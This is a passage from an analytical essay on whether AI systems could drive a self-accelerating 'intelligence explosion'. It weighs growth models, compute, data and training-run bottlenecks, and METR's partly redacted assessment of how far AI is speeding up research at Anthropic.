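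Experiments could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI workers in place of people to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask laboratory managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but even guesses of this kind are not available outside the companies.

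### Two feedback loops

The growth equation assumes that AI workers already do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues built a model that also covers the present, when AI helps people do the work. They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent.

One of their two feedback loops runs directly from existing methods to new ones. Better methods can make further improvements easier to find, or they can use up the easy improvements. The other loop runs through AI itself: better methods produce more capable AI, and more capable AI contributes more to finding the next methods. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two links. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if:

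strength of the direct loop + strength of the loop through AI > 1

This agrees with the simpler equation, in which the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and the loop through AI has a strength of λ, because labour rises in proportion to efficiency. The two strengths add up to more than 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. If β is 0.5, the sum is 1.1 when λ is 0.6 and 0.9 when λ is 0.4.

To put numbers on the loops, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. They rearrange the condition into three factors:

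r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better methods) > 1

They set r to 1 because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to have tripled each year. Their last factor is 6.5, the number of ECI points associated with each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute. The condition then holds if one ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

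The estimated gain in researchers' productivity is about 9 per cent a point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at that time and had since made them four times as productive, the gain Anthropic's staff reported in the survey about Mythos Preview. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

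Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet accelerating by itself. Their estimate seems to overstate AI's effect in one respect, because they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each additional point has probably been rising. If the first eight of the 16 points made researchers only 1.3 times as productive, the last eight would account for a further threefold gain, or about 15 per cent a point, which is roughly the threshold. Chan and colleagues also believe that the gains from newer systems are approaching the level that an intelligence explosion would require.

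The conclusion also depends heavily on the value of r. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and the estimated gain would already exceed it. The two studies do not measure exactly the same thing, since Cunningham and colleagues count experiment compute as part of research effort, but the uncertainty about r is still large enough to reverse Cunningham and colleagues' result.

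### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

A gain of 9 per cent a point would have to be about 1.8 times as large to reach the threshold. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the disagreement must come from the model's inputs.

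Most of the uncertainty is about how much one ECI point raises research effort. The table varies only the method of estimating this effect in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

| Basis for the estimate | Rise in research effort per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are 4 times as productive, and this raises all research effort equally | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Staff are 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimated from code output | 6% | 2.7 times |
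| Staff are 4 times as productive, but labour is only a third of research effort | 3% | 5.3 times |
| AI workers account for a tenth of research spending | 1.5–3% | 5–10 times |

The third row counts chips as well as people in a laboratory's research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the role of chips but leave it out of their calculation. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If research effort responds to each input in proportion to its share of spending, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60 per cent.

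The last row uses no survey data. Cunningham and colleagues report that making a model one ECI point more capable is about as useful as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of it. If AI workers account for a tenth of research spending, each ECI point raises total research effort by a tenth of that amount, or 1.5 to 3 per cent. Assuming a one-tenth share reproduces Naam's range exactly, but this assumption has the least evidence behind it, because no laboratory publishes what it spends on running AI workers for research.

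The share has also been changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. At the upper estimate of what a point is worth, the loop would reach the threshold once AI workers accounted for about half of research spending, but at the lower estimate it would not reach it even if they accounted for all of it. Rapid growth in spending on AI workers would also count as growth in research effort, which would lower r unless efficiency grew faster too.

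Naam's estimate is therefore a reasonable indication of how weak the loop may be now. It is a poor guide to the effect of human-level AI research effort, because AI would then, by definition, do the whole research job, and laboratories would have good reason to spend much more on it. Naam still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies, and accepts that better data could change the estimate.

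### Whether returns stay steady

All these calculations assume that the strength of the feedback stays constant, at least for a while. Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis rests largely on disputing that assumption. Thorstad argues that predicting an intelligence explosion means predicting that growth will keep accelerating over an enormous range of improvement, and that such an unusual claim needs much stronger evidence than a few years of rapid progress. Researchers in other fields have run into physical limits, inputs that cannot grow quickly, and ideas that become harder to find. Thorstad adds that in areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

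The growth equation already includes diminishing returns, and progress can accelerate despite them if research effort grows fast enough. This partly answers the concern that ideas get harder to find.

The argument from linear gains is less persuasive than it looks, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. ECI scores, for example, rise roughly linearly as compute grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues get the value of 6.5 from this relationship, but they define capability as the exponential of the score, and on that scale the same models improve exponentially. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much research a more capable model gets done, regardless of the scale used. Thorstad's examples would support the conclusion more directly if they measured how useful the extra performance was for making further improvements.

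An intelligence explosion also doesn't need steady returns forever. Ten doublings of efficiency would be a very large change even if returns collapsed afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. Anyone who replies this way gives up the claim that growth would continue to some extreme level, which is what Thorstad mainly attacks.

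One reason to expect returns to fall is that some improvements can happen only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and switching to Chinchilla scaling. Another reason is that other improvements have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that use.

AI may also improve only some of the methods that a laboratory needs. Suppose that training requires two processes that each take one unit of compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total compute falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Making the same process another million times as efficient would save less than 0.01 units more. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster.

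Thorstad is right that the evidence does not support extrapolating indefinitely, but it also does not support forecasting an imminent slowdown, because researchers have not measured how many improvements remain or how widely AI can contribute to them.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI accelerated its own development, it might not improve at everything at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI methods, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on narrow capabilities. An AI could become much better at optimising training programs, and so speed up the search for better ones, while making little progress at running a hospital.

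Faster progress in AI methods can accelerate broad capabilities only if better methods keep improving those capabilities, and this effect could weaken. A laboratory can test a faster training program immediately and generate as much practice as it wants, but data on the outcomes of medical or business decisions may be scarce and slow to arrive. AI methods could then improve at an accelerating rate while each improvement added less to broad capability than the one before.

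Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect it to include mathematics and programming as well as AI research. They admit the boundary between narrow and broad is not sharp. For example, a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

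The distinction weakens any inference from a rising ECI, because the index combines many benchmarks and equal gains in points could help research by very different amounts. The distinction also makes slow economic change weak evidence against an acceleration in AI research. The economy could still affect the loop later, since revenue from broadly useful AI pays for more chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

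### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity. If researchers differed only in how much they produced, enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Likewise, enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because some tasks may be beyond any number of such students or copies of the weak model.

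The alternative model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Doing an existing task better counts as efficiency, not capability. The model holds the number of people and chips fixed, and gives research output two upper limits:

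research output ≤ human researchers + equivalent AI researchers

research output ≤ human researchers × (1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

σ is again the elasticity of substitution, but now between research tasks instead of between code and other work. At σ = 0, the lower formula is Amdahl's law, which limits the speedup to ten times if people must do a tenth of the tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. AI progress could therefore speed up greatly before the remaining human tasks limited it, but only if there were enough AI workers to do all the other tasks.

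Progress can keep accelerating only if both limits rise fast enough. If AI became more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks still left to people would eventually hold up the work. If it learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory would have to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. Each limit has its own returns to research effort, and each value must exceed 1, however high the other is.

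Efficiency is the easier of the two to estimate. Tadepalli combines four sources into a growth rate of 0.92 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, which means efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year. Dividing that rate by staff growth of 0.86 on the same scale gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly from METR's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The time horizon of frontier models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46 per cent of that growth to better software. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. At these rates, software progress alone would shrink the share of work that only people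 can do by more than two thirds a year. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, far above the threshold.

Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress are fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability progress is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency progress is fast enough | 7% |
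| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Of the two kinds of progress, efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, and its growth rate accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

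This usefully corrects the common view that an explosion depends mainly on automating the last human tasks. But the result for capability depends on task length being a good measure of difficulty. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Choosing a research direction might take an experienced person an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. METR's tests also contain few of the vague decisions that research leaders make. If those decisions make up the remaining work, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon kept growing.

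The model describes the approach to human-level AI research effort better than what would follow. It always leaves some tasks to humans, and Tadepalli considers it unsuitable for studying full automation. It also leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research taste than any person, because it counts such taste only as greater efficiency on an existing task. If AI could do all the work, people would no longer hold it up, and the remaining requirement for an explosion in this kind of model would be returns to efficiency above 1. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is too close to that threshold, and too uncertain, to show whether the requirement would be met. The model also assumes that AI workers never wait for experiments, because the only computing power it includes is what runs the workers.

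## Computing power, data and training time as limits

Real AI researchers, unlike those in Tadepalli's model, would have to wait for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for each to run one experiment a week. If it adds 99,000 AI researchers but no chips, each researcher can run one experiment every 100 weeks. The AI researchers can still study old results, improve code and choose experiments more carefully. How much this helps depends on how well such work can replace experiments.

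### Replacing compute with labour

The elasticity of substitution, σ, described earlier how well code can replace other work. It can also describe how well research labour can replace experiment compute. The usual formula is:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and at σ = 1 the formula becomes compute^γ × labour^(1 − γ). The table shows the factor by which research effort rises as labour grows, with compute fixed and γ equal to one half.

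| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

Scarce compute caps progress, however much labour the laboratory adds, if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is below 1. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for the missing compute.

With γ at one half, the cap is twice the starting effort if σ is 0.5, 16 times if σ is 0.8 and 512 times if σ is 0.9. A value of σ slightly below 1 would therefore rule out endless acceleration but still allow a very large speed-up.

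### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per employee. In their model:

compute per researcher ∝ (wage / price of compute)^σ

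If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company whose elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58 will use six times as much compute per researcher, while one with a σ of 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much. The first version of the model gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute very well.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the largest training runs. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

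near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a full training run is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

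The two versions give opposite answers because they compare the same spending with different prices. The first uses the price of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages while wages took up a shrinking share of research budgets. Companies that shift spending towards something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace something else, so this version finds a high σ. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs were growing so fast. On this measure, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they have no good alternative, so σ is low.

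The value of σ matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. In the growth equation, progress accelerates if λ, the returns to extra researchers, exceeds β, the rate at which advances get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that the same condition applies if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × λ must exceed β, where γ is the weight of compute. Progress in the earlier accelerating example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, would then fade if γ were more than a sixth. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

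Their dataset is too small to settle the matter. It has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the variations they tried changed the first estimate considerably.

| Data used | σ, first version | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

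The margin of error for the estimate from 2020 onwards includes values below 1. Pricing compute differently puts the central estimate below 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar.

The weakest input is research compute, which the companies did not publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

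Later spending figures show how rough the assumption was. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. At OpenAI, everything else cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Using the wrong ratio would change σ if the true ratio shifted over the decade, but not if it stayed constant, because every year's figure would then be off by the same proportion.

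Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so even a precise estimate of σ might not apply to a workforce thousands of times larger.

### Whether small experiments are enough

If AI researchers could extrapolate no better than people, x would stay fixed and the second version's pessimistic conclusion would stand. If they learned to get the same information from ever smaller experiments, x would rise and they could run more useful tests on the same chips.

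In some cases, researchers can already predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a team that did this accurately for a model with 67 billion parameters, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But small models alone cannot show that such a prediction will hold, so researchers have to check it at a larger scale. Small experiments also cannot measure some abilities. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that models do no better than chance on certain benchmarks until they have been trained with a large amount of compute.

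*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that many small experiments mislead because researchers tune them badly. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings and used the best results to predict the error of larger models. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law, meaning a regular relationship between model size and error. With 64 the law was clear, and with 256 the law accurately predicted the error of models with up to 268 million parameters.

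Larger models performed well with a wider range of settings. About 8 per cent of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. A laboratory can therefore do most of its tuning on small models, which need far less compute. A single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Setting up and analysing thousands of tiny runs is tedious for people, but an AI workforce could do it easily, which is one practical way for labour to replace compute.

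Lourie and colleagues tested the method on the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a stable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this. A handful of billion-parameter runs produced results that favoured the design researchers now use. However, under one way of extending the curves, the rejected design performed better at sizes beyond those tested. Researchers who did not already know the answer might have needed a larger run to be sure.

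The predictions worked over roughly a tenfold range of model size, but beyond that range small sampling errors grew large. GPT-3 had about 650 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. The method also requires fixed training data, so it can't yet help a laboratory choose better data. These results suggest that small runs can replace many large ones, but that a laboratory would still need some large runs to check the most promising ideas, and these would become more expensive as frontier models grew.

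Choosing ideas better also saves compute. If one idea in a hundred works, a laboratory that could reject half of the bad ones without testing them would find almost twice as many improvements with the same chips. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could run experiments with less compute, switch to methods that need less of it, or find some algorithms by reasoning alone. Making experiments more efficient helps less if the laboratory then makes them all more ambitious. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms improve experiments and frontier training by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

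### Competing uses of chips

AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If each system needs a tenth of the compute, a laboratory can run ten times as many on the same chips, but the chips it uses for experiments can't run any more of them unless experiments also need less compute. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments, is below 1, it makes sense to spend a smaller share of compute on AI researchers as they need less of it, and give the rest to experiments.

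AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments, 20 per cent to generate training data and only 5 to 10 per cent to run its AI researchers. These shares are guesses, but even a small share could support a very large workforce. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is 20 million AI researchers, and a tenth of the inference compute behind that estimate would run two million.

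AI companies need the same chips for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models, mostly for users. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A company that moved chips from customers to research would lose some of the revenue that pays for new chips.

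The supply of chips can grow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But larger projects take longer to build, and Epoch AI's best guess is that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is below 1 and labour is plentiful, research effort can grow only as fast as experiment compute. AI researchers would then produce a one-time jump in research effort, after which it would grow only as fast as data centres are built.

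### Data

A larger AI workforce cannot make people write faster, so the supply of human-written training data could still limit progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Better methods can let models learn more from the same amount of data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind.

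Learning from checked attempts already drives AI progress in mathematics and coding, and it suits AI research better than many other fields. An agent can sometimes test a change to a training program within minutes, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, and the result may still be ambiguous.

The advantage is smaller for the most important decisions in AI research. If only a three-month training run can show whether a new design works at full scale, a laboratory that does one run at a time gets four results a year, which is very little practice for a model learning research taste. Each attempt also uses computing power, so using checked attempts in place of human text partly replaces the data shortage with a shortage of chips.

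Forethought doubted that data shortages would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, after examining the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The objection is weaker for AI research than for the economy as a whole, because AI has to master only one line of work to start speeding up its own development. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies have unmatched records of how their own staff do that work.

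Success at tasks whose results can be scored cleanly might not carry over to other work, as with the narrow acceleration described earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly.

### The length of a training run

Even with ample chips and data, a successor system takes time to train. Frontier training runs can last longer than the three months mentioned earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days to train. It also reports that runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020.

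If a company trains a model for too long, a competitor who starts later could use better chips and methods to produce a better one. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The longest training run* that, for this reason, runs were unlikely to exceed 14 or 15 months. Epoch AI has since put the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027.

Faster progress would lower that limit. In a simple version of the argument, a company that wants the best model by a certain date chooses the run length D that maximises:

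D × e^(−gD)

Starting a training run earlier gives a company more training time but commits it to older chips and methods. If the combined effectiveness of chips and methods grows exponentially at a yearly rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g years. If effectiveness triples each year, g is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) and the best run lasts about eleven months. If g were ten times higher, the best run would last about a month.

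A training run can therefore be shorter than three months, but with a fixed stock of chips, it then gets less compute. A one-month run gets a third of the compute of a three-month run, so methods must become three times as efficient to produce an equally capable model. The laboratory can use an efficiency gain to finish sooner, to train a better model, or to do some of each.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) uses a rough model to estimate how much retraining would delay such an explosion. In the model, training runs become shorter as methods improve, and progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If the first run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, it takes about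 twice as long and lasts more than seven months. These results come from simulations, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress.

A laboratory can also improve a model without repeating its initial training, which is the longest part. It can train the model further on selected examples or checkable tasks, give it better tools, or improve the software that lets it work as an agent. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped as much in particular areas as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times.

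These gains were specific to certain tasks, and a series of them might not produce a better researcher. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns the software around itself while the underlying model stays the same. Each round might take only seconds, but Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly. Training the existing model further can probably improve the agent more, though nobody knows how much more before the laboratory needs a new model.

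### Why growth to infinity needs ever-shorter rounds

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every small advance immediately helped to find the next. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether capability could reach infinity in finite time.

If every round adds a finite amount, capability can reach infinity only after infinitely many rounds. For this to happen in a finite period, the time per round has to shrink quickly towards zero. The table compares three cases in which the first round takes a year.

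| Time taken by each round | First 10 rounds | First 1,000 rounds | Infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 10 years | 1,000 years | Never finished |
| 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12/n) | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | Never finished |
| 12 months, then half as long each time | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

The times in the second row approach zero, but too slowly for their total to stay finite. Those in the third row shrink fast enough, but the tenth round would have to take 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. No known method can train a frontier model nearly that quickly.

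Capability must also grow without limit. The gain per generation can stay constant or even shrink, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Larger gains cannot make up for a generation time that stops falling.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If each round of improvement takes a year, and capability doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, grows eightfold in the third and sixteenfold in the fourth, it grows 1,024-fold in four years. If this pattern continues, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but capability is finite at every date. Ord argues that accelerating growth normally takes this form once a model includes the length of each round, whereas in the economists' usual equation any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

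Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time needed to produce each generation of AI can fall arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it quite plausible that progress will accelerate as AI takes over research from people and generations get shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can get no shorter, and later level off as improvements run out.

Ord's result counts strongly against an intelligence explosion in the economists' sense of growth to infinity, but much less against years of progress happening in a few months, which doesn't require infinite growth or endless acceleration.

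## Evidence from inside one AI laboratory

Much of the evidence so far comes from people outside the leading AI companies, or from figures the companies chose to publish. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively answers yes to both questions. People still directed the research, so the assessment covers progress towards human-level AI research effort, not what would happen after AI reached that level.

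### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list of the data, which also includes measurements from the main training run and from reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

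The benchmark scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. A company can use a model in its own research for some time before releasing it, so release dates alone give a misleading picture of progress. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) highlights that METR also obtained the date each model became available to most employees. These dates put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

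METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data and redact anything not already public. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so they were probably not trying to confirm a view they already held.

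### A steeper trend

Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of forum comments on METR's graph, gives the newer trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

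The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because an index of this kind estimates both each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores. If scores follow a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 100 per cent, going from 90 to 95 per cent on a benchmark takes nearly four times as large a gain in capability as going from 50 to 55 per cent. If the last few tasks are only slightly harder than the others, the same scores imply a much smaller gain. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models already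 scoring close to the maximum. The measured progress of the newest models therefore depends most on the assumption.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its later progress looks faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make those models a poor comparison.

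| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The overall judgement, which a few members of the team did not share, also draws on evidence other than benchmarks. It applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast at such tasks without improving twice as fast at choosing a research direction, and METR says the link between its figures and broader abilities is uncertain.

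A single large advance could also look like a faster trend. Suppose Anthropic had kept gaining 15 points a year but had made a one-time jump of 14 points with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its total for the year would be 29 points, the same as on the steeper trend, but the next year it would gain only 15. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could be consistent with this explanation. The unreleased models are evidence against it, because they continued to improve at the faster pace. However, dprkay found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The evidence for some lasting increase in pace is therefore stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

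### How much of the increase came from AI

METR's staff guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but they call this judgement substantially uncertain. They reached it partly by ruling out other causes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute was the most obvious alternative, since a company that suddenly spent more on each training run would get better models without better research.

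Other causes are harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR concluded that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of METR's grounds for that conclusion.

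The 80 per cent applies to the increase in pace, not to progress as a whole. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast. This assumes that the contributions of AI and other factors simply add up.

AI still contributed mainly by helping people, though staff described "signs of life" in more autonomous work on the most important parts of model training.

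### What Anthropic withheld

METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks.

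The missing bottleneck analysis would have been especially useful, because outside estimates disagree on how easily labour can replace experiment compute. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot tell whether METR measured, for instance, how long experiments wait for chips, or relied on what researchers told it. The conclusion also covers only a year, and a shortage of experiment compute that barely slows a laboratory at twice its old pace might slow it a great deal at ten times the old pace.

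Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them as commercially necessary. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached a conclusion.

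The assessment still has some value despite the redactions, because METR's staff saw evidence that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen, and they published results that weaken their own headline figure, such as the estimate of 1.4. But other groups cannot repeat the analysis, and the attribution to AI depends on the judgement of a few people.

### Anthropic's own estimates

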